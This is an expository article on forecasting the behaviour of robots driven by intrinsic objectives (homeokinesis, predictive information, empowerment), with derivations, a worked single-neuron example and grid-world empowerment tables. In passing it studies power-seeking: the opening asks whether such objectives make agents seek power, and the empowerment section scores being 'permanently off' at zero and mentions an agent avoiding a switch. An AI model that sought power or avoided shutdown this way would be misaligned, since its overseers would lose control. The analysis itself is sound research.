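# Predicting what embodied agents do under simple intrinsic objectives

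## Agents without a task: the ideas needed

A task-agnostic intrinsic objective is a quantity that an agent's control program raises or lowers. The program computes it from the agent's own sensors, actions and internal models, and it names no task. Roboticists have worked with such objectives since the late 1990s. These agents have no destination, score or teacher, yet they move, often in ways that an onlooker would take for purposeful. This raises the questions of how much of the behaviour someone could have predicted from the objective and the body, and whether such an objective makes an agent seek power.

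One such agent is a simulated dog that Ralf Der described in *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis* (2008). Each joint has a motor that receives a target angle and a sensor that measures the actual angle. The dog has no camera and cannot sense where it is. Der placed it inside three concentric square barriers of increasing height, with its controller in a "do nothing" state, and let a learning rule continuously adjust the controller to reduce a single number, the time-loop error. After a while the legs began to move more or less at random. The dog soon got over the innermost barrier, lingered at the second, and had reached the third about an hour after the start. There it eventually swung a hind leg up and climbed out. Nothing in the program refers to barriers, and the dog often turned back. Der attributes the crossings to leg movements that stay in close contact with whatever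 the legs touch, which makes a climb that looks deliberate more likely.

### Why leave out the task?

Der and Martius (2011), in *The Playful Machine*, start from a thought experiment about robots in a kind of paradise, with unlimited electric current and no needs or duties. They ask why such a robot should do anything, and what we can expect it to do. In practice, they propose letting a robot first discover what its body can do, then gently guiding its free play, and only afterwards storing the useful movements for tasks. Designers usually, by contrast, pick a goal first and then build a controller for it. Der and Martius hoped for open-ended development, in which a robot keeps finding new skills without an engineer specifying each one.

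A second reason to study agents without a task is that a robot may have to learn to use an unfamiliar body, and random trial and error scales badly. Der's simulated humanoid, for example, has 15 degrees of freedom. If each could take only three positions, the body would have over 14 million postures, and trying one per second would take more than five months. There are many more sequences of postures. In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, Martius, Der and Ay (2013) replaced the random number generator with a rule that computes each change of behaviour from the robot's own recent sensor values. This keeps exploration close to movements that the body and its surroundings favour. They wrote that it would "presumably" speed up later learning of real tasks.

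Der, Steinmetz and Pasemann (1999), in *Homeokinesis*, noted that individual learning speeds up artificial evolution enormously but needs specific learning goals, which are hard to find. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, argued that death gives evolution too little feedback to explain how well animals cope, and conjectured that a universal, locally computable measure of how good a situation is might help individuals survive. Animals vary their response to the same stimulus, and biologists disagree about whether the variation comes from quantum effects, thermal noise or some deterministic internal process. Martius and colleagues showed that a deterministic process is enough to produce varied behaviour in a robot, but left open whether animals work the same way.

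These motives explain what people require of a candidate objective. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) ask that it be independent of any task, be computable from the agent's own point of view, apply to many kinds of sensors and motors without retuning, and respond to differences between bodies. The last two requirements mean that the same formula must produce different behaviour in different robots, so the formula alone is not enough to predict what a robot will do.

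### The sensorimotor loop

At each time step t, the agent's sensors produce a list of numbers, s(t), and the controller, a function K, turns them into motor values, a(t) = K(s(t)). The motors move the body, which acts on the world, and the result determines the next sensor values, s(t+1). This cycle is called the sensorimotor loop. The controllers in this field are often tiny. Martius and colleagues used a single layer of neurons, K(s) = tanh(Cs + h). The matrix C sets how strongly each sensor affects each motor, the vector h shifts the motors' resting values, and the S-shaped function tanh keeps every motor value between −1 and 1.

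The agent also carries a forward model φ, a learned predictor of its next sensor values from its current sensor values and action:

s(t+1) = φ(s(t), a(t)) + ξ(t+1)

Here ξ is the forward model's prediction error. Martius and colleagues used a linear forward model, which is far too simple to describe a humanoid, and compensated with a high learning rate, so that the model keeps adapting to what the robot is currently doing. Such a model is only a local approximation and contains no general knowledge of the body.

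Embodiment is the way an agent's body, sensors and motors couple it to its surroundings and so shape its behaviour. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, locate it in two links of the loop, the one from the state of the world to the sensors and the one from actions to the next state of the world. The dog's leg reaches the commanded angle if it swings freely, but not if it is heavy or jammed against a barrier. The gap between commanded and actual angle is the only information the controller receives about its body and the ground. Der also gave the dog a spherical trunk in place of the invisible box that had kept it from toppling. With this trunk, the dog could right itself from almost any fall by thrashing its legs until they catapulted it up, and it tended to be much jumpier. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot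 Interaction* (2020) likewise notes that the predictive information formalism yields different behaviour in different bodies.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Two of the three main objectives come from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for communication lines. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it:

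H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information measures how much one variable, Y, reveals about another, X. It is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). For example, a bumper sensor might read "touch" half the time and "no touch" otherwise, with each reading repeating the previous one nine times in ten. The uncertainty about the next reading is 1 bit, and knowing the previous reading reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between successive readings is 0.53 bits. Mutual information between past and future is high only when the readings are both varied and predictable. It is zero if each reading is independent of the ones before it, and also if the sensor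 is stuck on "touch", since there is then no uncertainty to remove.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that a sender could achieve between what it sends and what arrives, over all possible ways of choosing what to send:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Suppose a robot has two actions, "left" and "right", and a sensor that shows which side it ended up on. If the wheels never slip, the capacity is 1 bit. If they slip one time in ten and take the robot to the wrong side, it is 0.53 bits, and with the motors disconnected it is zero. If the robot always chooses left, the mutual information between its actual actions and its sensor is zero, because the actions never vary, but the capacity is unchanged. Klyubin and colleagues stress this difference. Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show which variable affects the other, whereas capacity assumes complete control over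 the sending end and so measures causal influence.

### Attractors, bifurcations and sensitivity

The whole loop, including the body and the world, is a dynamical system, meaning that its present state determines the next one, apart from noise. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. The bottom is an attractor, a state or repeating pattern that the system settles into, and the starting points that lead there make up its basin. The swing of a pendulum clock is also an attractor, because the clock returns to the same swing after a nudge. A steady rolling gait can be an attractor in the same way.

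A bifurcation occurs when a small change in a setting changes which attractors a system has. The smallest example in this literature is one neuron whose output returns to it as its next input, s(t+1) = tanh(C·s(t) + h). With h at zero and the feedback strength C below 1, every starting value decays to zero. Above 1, that resting state becomes unstable and two stable states appear, which at C = 1.2 lie near +0.66 and −0.66. If h is then lowered slowly with C held at 1.2, a system in the upper state stays there until h passes about −0.06, where that state vanishes and the output jumps to the lower one. The system remains in the lower state when h returns to zero, so an observer needs to know its history as well as its present settings to tell which state it is in.

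Real loops have more attractors than that, even with very simple controllers. Sándor, Jahn and colleagues (2015), in *The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system*, simulated a barrel that rolls by shifting a ball along a rod inside it, under the control of a single neuron. This robot has no intrinsic objective, so it helps show how much behavior the loop produces by itself. At one setting of the neuron they found three stable patterns: the barrel stands still while the ball oscillates, rolls with one oscillation per turn, or rolls with three. The starting conditions determine which pattern appears, and an outside push can switch between them. At other settings the ball's motor becomes active only if the barrel is already rolling, and holding either the barrel or the neuron's threshold fixed stops the motion. Sándor, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Kick control*, used short commands to move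 simulated and real wheeled robots between such attractors.

Near a boundary, small differences can have large effects. Lowering the adaptation rate of the barrel's neuron from 0.019 to 0.017 turned a slow roll into rocking in place. Changing the setting while the barrel rocked then made it roll off to the left or right, depending on when in the cycle the change came. Chaotic motion is sensitive to initial conditions throughout, with tiny differences growing by a roughly constant factor at each step. If an error doubles at each step, a millimetre becomes about a metre in ten steps, and measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten steps.

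### Three objectives

Homeokinesis is the principle that a controller should stay sensitive to its sensors while its behaviour stays predictable to its own forward model. Der, Steinmetz and Pasemann introduced it in 1999, and Der developed it over the following decade. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's possible action sequences to its later sensor values. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of an agent's sensor values. Nihat Ay, Ralf Der and colleagues proposed it as an objective for robots in 2008.

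The name homeokinesis plays on homeostasis, the way organisms hold body temperature or blood sugar steady. The 1999 version learned from the misfit between the robot's behaviour and the model's prediction. A robot can keep that misfit small by sitting still. Der's short summary, also called *Homeokinesis*, reports that robots with a forward-predicting model became active only when driven from outside, whereas a model that works backwards in time made them active without that, because running the dynamics backwards amplifies small fluctuations. The time-loop error builds on this by carrying the prediction error back through the loop to the previous sensor values.

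Homeokinesis and predictive information depend on the path the agent has actually taken, whereas empowerment depends on the paths it could take from where it is. Salge and colleagues describe this as the difference between asking what would be a good thing to do and what would be a good state to be in. A robot parked in the middle of an empty room has constant sensor readings and so no predictive information, but its empowerment may be high because it could drive off in any direction and would sense the difference. An empowerment-driven agent works out how much it could bring about from each state within reach and moves to the state where that is greatest. It does not act out the mixture of actions that achieves the capacity. Klyubin and colleagues motivated the measure with a chimpanzee's social status and a person's money, which give their owners more options and which people ordinarily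 count as forms of power.

In a small world with known rules, someone can calculate the empowerment of every location before the agent moves, and use it to predict where the agent will tend to go. Predictive information generally can't be calculated in advance this way, because its value at a location depends on how the agent behaves there. In the robots of Martius and colleagues, following the objective destabilises whatever pattern the robot has settled into, which changes the values that the learning rule is trying to increase.

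### What a forecast can specify

People who call such behaviour predictable or unpredictable often mean different things. A forecast may cover only the general regime, for example that the robot will become and stay active without settling into wild thrashing. A more specific forecast names the behavioural modes, which are coordinated patterns of movement, such as rolling or swinging, that will appear and last for a while. The most demanding forecast gives the exact trajectory, with every joint angle at every moment.

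Success at one level of prediction implies little about success at the next. Someone who knows the barrel's settings can list its three patterns without knowing which will occur, and someone who also knows the starting conditions can often name the pattern. Der calls all the behaviours of the homeokinetic robots "contingent", meaning that the same scenario can unfold in very different ways, but swinging legs and barrier-probing are regular enough to describe as typical. The levels remain distinct even when the learning rule is deterministic. The rule of Martius and colleagues contains no randomness, yet they say that the exact source of the variations looks "indecipherable" from outside. One can obtain a simulated robot's trajectory by running the same program again from the same starting state, but this repeats the run instead of predicting it. Even this is impossible with a physical robot,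 since nobody can restore its starting state exactly.

Explaining a behavior after a run is also different from forecasting it beforehand. When Der suspended the dog in the air, its legs fell into coordinated swinging after 20 to 50 minutes, sometimes in phase and sometimes in opposition. Der argues that the dog's mechanics look the same with time reversed and that the learning rule preserves this symmetry, which makes a collective oscillation the most natural mode. The argument is plausible, but it was made after the movement was observed, and someone might have found an equally plausible argument for a different movement. It would count as a forecast if someone applied it to a new body before the run and said which movements would refute it.

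The barrel study contains both kinds of claim. For a rod held at a fixed angle, Sándor and colleagues calculated from the equations of motion where the ball should stop resting and begin to oscillate. For the freely rolling barrel, they ran the simulator and recorded which patterns appeared. They then sketched by hand the unstable motions that would explain where those patterns end, and marked them with question marks.

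## What the mathematics predicts for homeokinesis and predictive information

Homeokinesis and predictive information each have an explicit rule for changing the controller, so we can work out what the rule will do to a small agent before running it. For a single neuron connected to its own sensor, the equations predict the feedback strength the neuron will reach, the point at which it will flip from one state to the other, and that it will keep flipping. They predict much less for a robot with many joints, partly because of the body and partly because the rules need approximations to run at all.

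### The time-loop error

Inserting the controller K into the forward model φ gives a single function, ψ(s) = φ(s, K(s)), from the present sensor values to the predicted next ones. The values that actually arrive differ from the prediction by the error ξ:

s(t+1) = ψ(s(t)) + ξ(t+1)

The forward model learns by reducing ξ. A controller that also learned by reducing ξ could leave the robot sitting still. Der and Martius (2011) explain in *A General Approach to Self-Organization* that such a controller works to damp the later effects of every unpredictable disturbance, and a resting robot has only small disturbances to start it moving.

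Homeokinesis therefore uses the error in another way. Once s(t+1) has arrived, one can ask by how much the earlier sensor values would have had to differ for the prediction to come out right. This shift, v, satisfies

ψ(s(t) + v) = s(t+1)

If v is small, ψ(s + v) is close to ψ(s) + Lv. Here L is the Jacobian matrix of the loop, whose entry in row i and column j is the change in predicted sensor i per unit change in present sensor j. Smith, Dharmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep recurrent neural networks for self-organising robot control*, set out the remaining steps. Comparing the last two equations gives ξ = Lv, hence v = L⁻¹ξ, and the time-loop error is the squared length of v:

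E = |v|² = ξᵀ(LLᵀ)⁻¹ξ

With one sensor, L is the slope of the loop and E = ξ²/L². Suppose the prediction misses by 0.1. If the slope is 0.5, the earlier reading would have had to be off by 0.2 to explain the miss, and E is 0.04. If the slope is 2, a shift of 0.05 is enough, and E is 0.0025. The prediction error is the same in both cases, but the more sensitive loop has a sixteenth of the time-loop error. E is low when the loop is predictable (small ξ), sensitive (large L), or both.

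The controller's parameters then move a small step downhill on E at every time step. For an entry of the controller matrix C, with learning rate ε, the step is

ΔC_ij = −ε ∂E/∂C_ij = 2ε vᵀL⁻¹(∂L/∂C_ij)v

This formula differentiates only L, so it raises sensitivity and leaves the reduction of ξ to the forward model, which runs its own gradient descent at the same time. Predictability still affects the controller, because the step grows with the square of the error. A well-predicted movement changes the controller only slightly and so tends to last, whereas a badly predicted one soon gives way to another. *Robot Learning by Guided Self-Organization* (Martius, Der and Herrmann, 2014) describes a two-wheeled robot that drives into an obstacle. The wheels stop, the error becomes large, and the controller quickly stops the motors and then drives the robot off in the free direction.

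In Der's account, sensitivity drives the robot towards chaos and predictability restrains it. In the equations, much of the restraint comes from the shape of the controller's neurons. With the tanh controller and a linear forward model, the Jacobian is

L = VG′C + T

where V and T are the model's matrices for actions and sensor values, and G′ contains the slopes of the tanh functions at their present operating points. Increasing C at first makes L larger. But a large C also pushes the neurons towards the flat ends of the tanh curve, where G′ is almost zero and the motors no longer respond to the sensors, and there L shrinks and E shoots up.

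E also goes to infinity when C is zero. Der (2014), in *On the Role of Embodiment for Self-Organizing Robots*, describes both places as singularities that repel the controller and attributes them to running the model backwards in time. These singularities support the forecast that, with almost any body, a homeokinetic robot will quickly leave the "do nothing" state and will not stay for long with its motor commands jammed at their limits.

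### Predictive information in a moving window

Written with entropies, the predictive information of the sensor values is

I = H(S_future) − H(S_future | S_past)

Estimating predictive information for whole pasts and futures would take far too much data, so Martius and colleagues use a single step, H(S(t)) − H(S(t) | S(t−1)). The two quantities are equal if the present sensor readings contain all the past information that helps predict the future. This is seldom true of a robot (a joint angle, for example, does not show which way the joint is moving), so they adopt the one-step version as a definition.

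A second difficulty is that entropy belongs to a probability distribution, and people normally estimate a distribution by watching a system whose habits stay the same. A robot that rocks for ten minutes and then rolls for ten has no such distribution, and the pooled statistics would describe neither movement. Martius and colleagues therefore look back only τ steps, take the state at the start of that window as given, and consider how far the possible continuations spread from there. This is the time-local predictive information:

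TiPI = I(S(t); S(t−1) | S(t−τ) = s(t−τ))

Nobody can restart a robot thousands of times from one state to measure that spread, but the forward model provides an estimate. Let δs be the gap between the actual sensor values and the noise-free forecast made at the start of the window. Each step passes the old gap through the loop and adds a new error, so δs(t) ≈ L δs(t−1) + ξ(t). If the errors are small and Gaussian, the TiPI becomes

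TiPI = ½ ln|Σ| − ½ ln|D|

where Σ is the covariance matrix of δs, D is that of ξ, and the bars denote determinants. A determinant of this kind measures the size of a cloud of points. The formula therefore compares the cloud of outcomes at the end of the window with the cloud that one step's errors would produce. For τ = 1 the two are identical and the TiPI is zero. For τ = 2, the shortest useful window, Σ = D + LDLᵀ. With a single sensor the noise then cancels, leaving

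TiPI = ½ ln(1 + L²)

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

To turn this into a learning rule, Martius and colleagues drop the term with D. They assume that the size of the prediction errors does not depend on the controller's parameters, and defend this by noting that their very simple controllers produce well-predictable behaviour. The assumption matters because the D term penalises unpredictability. Without that term, the rule only enlarges the cloud by amplifying small deviations, and they say its main effect is to make the system less stable. If a controller were elaborate enough to cause unpredictability, the rule could reduce the quantity it is supposed to increase.

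For the tanh controller and a two-step window, the rule is

ΔC_ij = ε(δμ_i δs_j − γ_i a_i s_j)

Δh_i = −ε γ_i a_i

Here δs_j is the deviation at sensor j one step ago, and δμ_i is the deviation that followed, traced back through the forward model to motor neuron i. The factor γ_i = 2(Cδs)_i δμ_i is usually positive.

The first term of ΔC is a form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when both of its ends are active together. Here the activity consists of deviations. If an unexpected reading at sensor j leads, through motor i, to a further deviation in the next reading, the connection from j to i grows and the next disturbance has a larger effect. The second term is anti-Hebbian and uses the ordinary signals. It weakens a connection whose input and output are both large and of the same sign, which pulls the neuron back from the flat ends of its curve. In a purely linear loop,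 nothing counteracts the first term, and the movement eventually grows without limit. With both terms, the motor neurons end up where they react most strongly to changes in their input.

### One neuron, worked through

The smallest complete case is the self-connected neuron, s(t+1) = tanh(C·s(t) + h), with a little noise. At C = 1.2 it has an upper and a lower stable state, and Martius and colleagues let the learning rule itself change h. Writing a for the neuron's output, the slope of the loop is L = C(1 − a²), and the rule reduces to

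ΔC = γ(1/(2C) − s·a), Δh = −γa, with γ = 2εL²/(1 + L²)

Suppose first that C stays at 1.2 and that h changes slowly enough for the neuron to remain close to its resting state. The equations then give these values:

| Stage | h | State s | Slope L | TiPI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper state, no bias | 0 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Upper state, partway | −0.030 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Upper state about to vanish | −0.056 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
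| Lower state, just after the jump | −0.056 | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

In the upper state the output is positive, so Δh is negative and h falls. The state moves towards the steeper middle of the tanh curve, which raises the slope and the TiPI. Small deviations die out while the slope is below 1, and the upper state disappears when the slope reaches 1. This happens at s² = 1 − 1/1.2, or s = 0.408, where the bias is h = tanh⁻¹(0.408) − 1.2 × 0.408 = −0.056. The neuron then drops through zero, where the slope briefly reaches 1.2 and the TiPI 0.45, and settles in the lower state, where the TiPI is lower than it was at the start. The output is now negative, so h rises, and at h = +0.056 the neuron jumps back to the upper state.

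Martius and colleagues call this a self-induced hysteresis oscillation. In their simulation at C = 1.2, the TiPI climbs steadily and drops back at each jump, as expected from the table. The equations also give the approximate timing. With ε = 0.001, h initially falls by about 0.0004 per step, so it takes roughly 130 steps to get from zero to the edge.

If C can also change, it increases when 2C·s·a is below 1 and decreases when the product is above 1. With h held at zero, the two tendencies balance at C ≈ 1.19. When h oscillates, C grows while the state is near the middle of the curve and shrinks just after each jump. In the simulations, C rises from a low starting value and then fluctuates around 1.2.

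The parameters never settle because there is no state of maximum TiPI to settle in. Along the upper branch, TiPI is highest at the point where the branch ends, so a rule that increases TiPI drives the parameters towards the point where that state disappears. Martius and colleagues think the same interplay takes place in complex robots. They prefer "exploration dynamics" to "learning" because the process does not converge on a final behaviour.

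### The same neuron in an infinite window

The restlessness depends on the short window. Even if h never changes, noise will occasionally switch the neuron from one state to the other, so an unlimited recording would include both states many times. If switches are rare, each reading predicts which state the neuron will be in at the next. This alone contributes nearly 1 bit (0.69 nats) of predictive information when the two states are equally likely, but less than half a bit when the neuron spends nine-tenths of its time in one of them. Predictive information measured over an infinite window is therefore greatest when h = 0, and a rule that maximises it will bring h to zero and keep it there. Earlier work by Der and colleagues, in which h was zero throughout, found that C also converges, to a value slightly above 1 at which the neuron has two states but noise can still switch it between them.

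The same formula, applied to the same neuron, predicts either a fixed point or a permanent oscillation, depending on the length of the window. To predict the behaviour of a robot that maximises predictive information, we therefore also need to know the window length. For a robot, the short window is arguably more relevant, because the waiting time for a noise-driven jump grows exponentially with the stability of the state. Martius and colleagues note that this wait can exceed the duration of any behaviour by orders of magnitude.

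### Where the two objectives agree

For the single neuron, the time-loop error leads to almost the same equations. Carrying out the gradient descent on E = ξ²/L² gives

ΔC = γ′(1/(2C) − s·a), Δh = −γ′a, with γ′ = 4εξ²/L²

Only the rate factor differs. At a given ξ, both E and the TiPI depend only on the slope, and a steeper slope lowers E and raises the TiPI. Martius and colleagues noted this agreement, which means that homeokinesis also predicts the hysteresis oscillation.

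The rates do matter near the resting state C = 0. The homeokinetic rate becomes infinite as the slope approaches zero, which is the repelling singularity again. The TiPI rate falls to zero there, so C = 0 is an unstable equilibrium that the neuron leaves slowly, and only if perturbed. The homeokinetic rate is also proportional to the squared prediction error, so a perfectly predicted neuron would stop adapting, whereas the TiPI rule continues to operate even in the limit of no noise.

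With two or more sensors, the objectives diverge. Suppose a loop shrinks deviations to a tenth in one direction and passes them on unchanged in another, with equal noise in both. The time-loop error depends on the inverse square of each factor, so its gradient acts a thousand times more strongly on the damped direction. The gradient of the two-step TiPI acts about five times more strongly on the undamped direction. By this calculation, homeokinesis should tend to strengthen movements the robot is suppressing, while predictive information should tend to strengthen those the body already sustains. In practice the tanh curves limit both tendencies, and the robots' behaviour need not differ as much as these ratios do.

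Martius, Der and Herrmann tested the prediction of a slightly unstable loop on a body whose equations nobody can solve, a simulated cricket with twelve motor-driven joints and fourteen passive ones. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the linearised map from present to future sensor values, which would be 1 if small disturbances neither grew nor faded. It averaged about 1.2, close to the feedback strength of the single neuron. This is modest evidence because they report one run at each noise level, but the eigenvalue could have differed from the value that the one-dimensional theory predicted.

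### Linear loops: frequency and resonance

Other exact results come from linear systems, in which the controller is a matrix and no tanh limits the output. *Information-driven self-organization* (Ay, Bernigau and colleagues, 2011) uses an infinite window, for which the predictive information of one sensor is −½ ln(1 − L²). This is 0.14 nats at a slope L of 0.5, 0.83 at 0.9 and 1.96 at 0.99, and it has no finite value at 1. The objective always increases as the slope approaches 1, and a rule that overshoots leaves the region where the quantity exists. The two-step formula, ½ ln(1 + L²), is finite at every slope, which is one advantage of a short window.

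Two sensors are enough for an oscillation, because the loop can rotate the pair of readings by some angle at each step. The angle sets the frequency of the movement, and the factor r by which the loop shrinks deviations sets how quickly the movement fades. With equal noise in both sensors, the predictive information is −ln(1 − r²), which does not depend on the angle. Maximising it therefore favours oscillations that persist, whatever their frequency. In one linear system, a noisy oscillator, maximising predictive information made the controller sweep through all the available frequencies. The formula explains why nothing holds the frequency in place, but not why the frequency should move steadily across the range. Martius and colleagues mention a counterpart in two-dimensional nonlinear systems, where a second-order hysteresis takes the self-induced oscillation through a range of frequencies.

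The outcome changes if the world has an oscillation of its own. Ay and colleagues built a two-dimensional system to imitate a body with a latent rhythm of locomotion, one that the body can support but does not produce unaided. Maximising predictive information made the controller resonate with this rhythm and amplify it. A body that tends to oscillate at some frequency already carries deviations from one time step to the next, and the Hebbian term builds on the resulting correlations.

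For this kind of system, the mathematics does predict a behavioural mode, because anyone who measured the body's natural frequency could predict the rhythm at which the robot will move. A linear model describes a spring or a pendulum in small swings fairly well, but it is inaccurate for a foot that strikes the ground. A body with many joints also has many natural frequencies, and these results do not show which one the robot will adopt.

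### Approximations between the objective and the robot

The equations that run on a robot differ from the objectives in several ways. The expansion that produces the Jacobian assumes small errors, and the formula for the TiPI assumes that they are also Gaussian. A collision with a wall, when an observer would most like to predict the robot's next move, violates both assumptions. The window is also only two time steps long, while one swing of a leg takes many. The rule has no term for how a disturbance develops over a whole swing, so any coordination on that scale has to come from the body or from the accumulation of many small updates.

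The gradient is itself an estimate, because the exact gradient is an average over many continuations from the same starting state and a robot experiences only one. Martius and colleagues use that single sample, a method they call the one-shot gradient. With a tiny learning rate, successive samples would average out. The researchers deliberately keep the rate finite, and often quite large, so that changes in behaviour follow from what the robot has just sensed. They describe the result as "just a rough approximation of the original TiPI".

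Another shortcut affects even the single neuron. The derivation treats the present state as given when it works out the effect of changing C, although the resting state moves with C. With h at zero, the rule settles at C ≈ 1.19, where the neuron's TiPI is 0.20 nats. At C = 1.1 it would be 0.26. The rule therefore does not find the feedback strength with the highest resting TiPI, and maximising the objective directly would give the wrong forecast. Martius and colleagues compensate by multiplying the anti-Hebbian term by a "sense" parameter, which they set by experience.

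Homeokinesis needs the inverse of L, which does not exist if there are more sensors than motors and the model predicts from actions alone. Martius, Der and Herrmann therefore use a pseudo-inverse, the nearest equivalent for such a matrix. The experimenter must also choose the ratio of the controller's learning rate to the model's, because neither the objective nor the body determines it. Smith and colleagues call this ratio "critical" for what the robot does.

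A forecast therefore has to start from the learning rule and its actual settings, not just the name of the objective. Der and Martius later moved further from objectives of this kind. In *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots*, they observe that a steady rhythm such as walking keeps every joint moving but leaves the correlations between the joints' velocities constant. Their newer rule adjusts the controller until it matches the correlations that its own movements produce. A repeating movement can then last only if it regenerates the controller that produces it, and in principle one could check a proposed gait against that condition. They report that with each step away from the time-loop error, the controllers became simpler and could handle a wider range of robots.

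### Behaviour as broken symmetry

The equations so far don't predict which movements a complicated body will make. Der's 2014 chapter offers a general answer based on symmetry. He wrote it to counter the suspicion that a robot with nothing specified from outside must be completely unpredictable.

The single neuron illustrates the idea. With h = 0, its equations stay the same if the signs of s and h are reversed, so they don't favour the upper state over the lower. Resting at zero preserves this symmetry. Once C passes 1, the neuron has to leave zero, and a tiny fluctuation determines which way it goes. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The equations predict that the symmetry will break and what the possible outcomes are, but not which one will occur.

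A robot has more symmetries. Its left and right sides may be mirror images, and on a flat floor the physics is the same at every location and in every direction. Der starts the robot from what he calls the least biased initialisation, with C and h at zero, so that the controller does not favour any movement over another. The learning rule does not distinguish left from right or one direction from another, but it makes the robot active, which must break some of the symmetries. His rule of thumb is that the robot will be active while keeping as many of them as possible.

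Der tried this on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle on an elastic floor, whose only sensors measure wheel speed. With a learning rate above 0.01, the vehicle turned left and right and drove back and forth with no visible regularity, and Der concedes that the rule of thumb fails at these rates. At 0.001, it wandered for a while and then drew a large, intricate and very regular pattern around a fixed centre. Locations are no longer all equivalent in a circular pattern, because it has a centre, but directions still are. The controller's four connection strengths also reflected this symmetry, forming almost exactly a rotation matrix, which a single angle describes.

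He then increased the size of the wheels from 1 to 1.1, and the vehicle drew a wiggly band along a straight line. At 1.15 it went back to circles, with different details. Der points out that a line also preserves a symmetry, since it looks the same after a shift along its length. But this weakens the rule as a forecast, because both patterns satisfy it and nothing in the argument indicated beforehand that wheels ten per cent larger would produce a line instead of circles. The rule does exclude lasting patterns with no symmetry at slow learning rates, so it still narrows down the possible modes.

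Der also has an argument that does not depend on symmetry. The robot's initial pose and controller values determine the whole simulated run, so a completely irregular path would require infinite information in those starting values. Many starting values can lead to the same regular path, which makes regular paths more probable and would explain a general tendency towards order. But the irregular driving at high learning rates came from the same kind of starting values, so the argument can hold only with some condition on the learning rate.

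The rule also depends on what the robot can sense. A suspended humanoid that had developed a symmetrical swimming motion began to turn somersaults when Der added a sensor for the rotation of its trunk. Both movements preserve symmetry, as Der says, but he again made this interpretation after the run. On a six-legged robot, the rule fits both the swaying that usually appears first and the jumping that follows. The robot's controller provides stronger evidence, because the connections to each shoulder joint followed nearly the same scheme, as one would expect if the body's symmetry had carried over into the controller matrix.

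Most of these experiments used a variant of the predictive information rule that Der introduced intuitively rather than deriving it from an objective. It replaces the prediction errors with changes in the sensor values. Several of the experiments would have been impossible with the time-loop error, because it has a singularity at C = 0 and so the robot cannot start from the unbiased state. The symmetry argument requires only a learning rule without built-in preferences, so it should extend to homeokinesis. Der had made an earlier version of it for the swinging legs of his dog. The exact results for the neuron and linear loops do not carry over in the same way.

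This mathematics does not predict exact trajectories for any robot with a realistic body. When Der froze the controller of the circling vehicle, the vehicle began to trace a new regular pattern, and the same frozen controller could produce several patterns, depending on how the vehicle was moving at the moment of freezing. Knowing every connection strength would therefore not be enough to identify the movement. A few lines of algebra give the duration of behaviours and the transitions between them for the single neuron, but Martius, Der and Herrmann call both "hard to predict" in homeokinetic robots.

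## What the mathematics predicts for empowerment

Empowerment is a better starting point for forecasts than homeokinesis or predictive information, because a state's score doesn't depend on the agent's past behavior. In a small grid world with known rules, these forecasts are nearly exact. But small changes to the agent can easily overturn them. A different sensor or one more step of lookahead can make it avoid a switch it would otherwise have stepped on.

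### A score, and a rule for acting on it

The n-step empowerment of a state r is the channel capacity from the agent's next n actions to the sensor reading that follows them:

E_n(r) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(S(t+n); Aⁿ | r)

Here Aⁿ is a whole sequence of n actions, S(t+n) is the reading after the last of them, and p(aⁿ) is a way of choosing among sequences. In a deterministic world each sequence leads to exactly one reading, and the best choice makes all the reachable readings equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, show that the formula then becomes a matter of counting:

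E_n(r) = log₂(number of different readings the agent can reach in n steps)

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising choice of actions as only "a device for scoring the state". The designer has to add a separate rule to produce behaviour, usually a greedy one in which the agent takes the action that leads to the next state with the highest empowerment. If an action has several possible results, the agent averages their scores.

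### Two steps on a grid

Suppose an agent on a square grid can move in any of four directions or stay put, as in the first maze experiments of Klyubin and colleagues. Walls block its moves, and it senses which cell it is in. These five actions give 25 two-step sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. For example, north then east leads to the same cell as east then north. On open floor the 25 sequences reach 13 cells, so the agent's two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

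The table gives the two-step scores for several positions. The last two columns are for an agent that has the same body but senses only its east-west position. An agent that is off can never act again, and its sensor keeps showing where it stopped.

| Position | Cells reachable | Bits | Columns reachable | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner of a room | 6 | 2.58 | 3 | 1.58 |
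| East–west corridor | 5 | 2.32 | 5 | 2.32 |
| North–south corridor | 5 | 2.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead end, east–west | 3 | 1.58 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Dead end, north–south | 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Permanently off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open floor, shutdown after two more moves | 13 | 3.70 | 5 | 2.32 |

With the full sensor, a greedy agent that starts in the corner of a large room moves in turn to cells with 8, 11, 12 and 13 possible outcomes. Ties at the first and third moves allow four routes, all ending in the same cell, with two free cells between the agent and each of the corner's two walls. Staying there and moving further from the walls both lead to 13 outcomes, so whether the agent stops or wanders across the open floor depends on how its program breaks ties.

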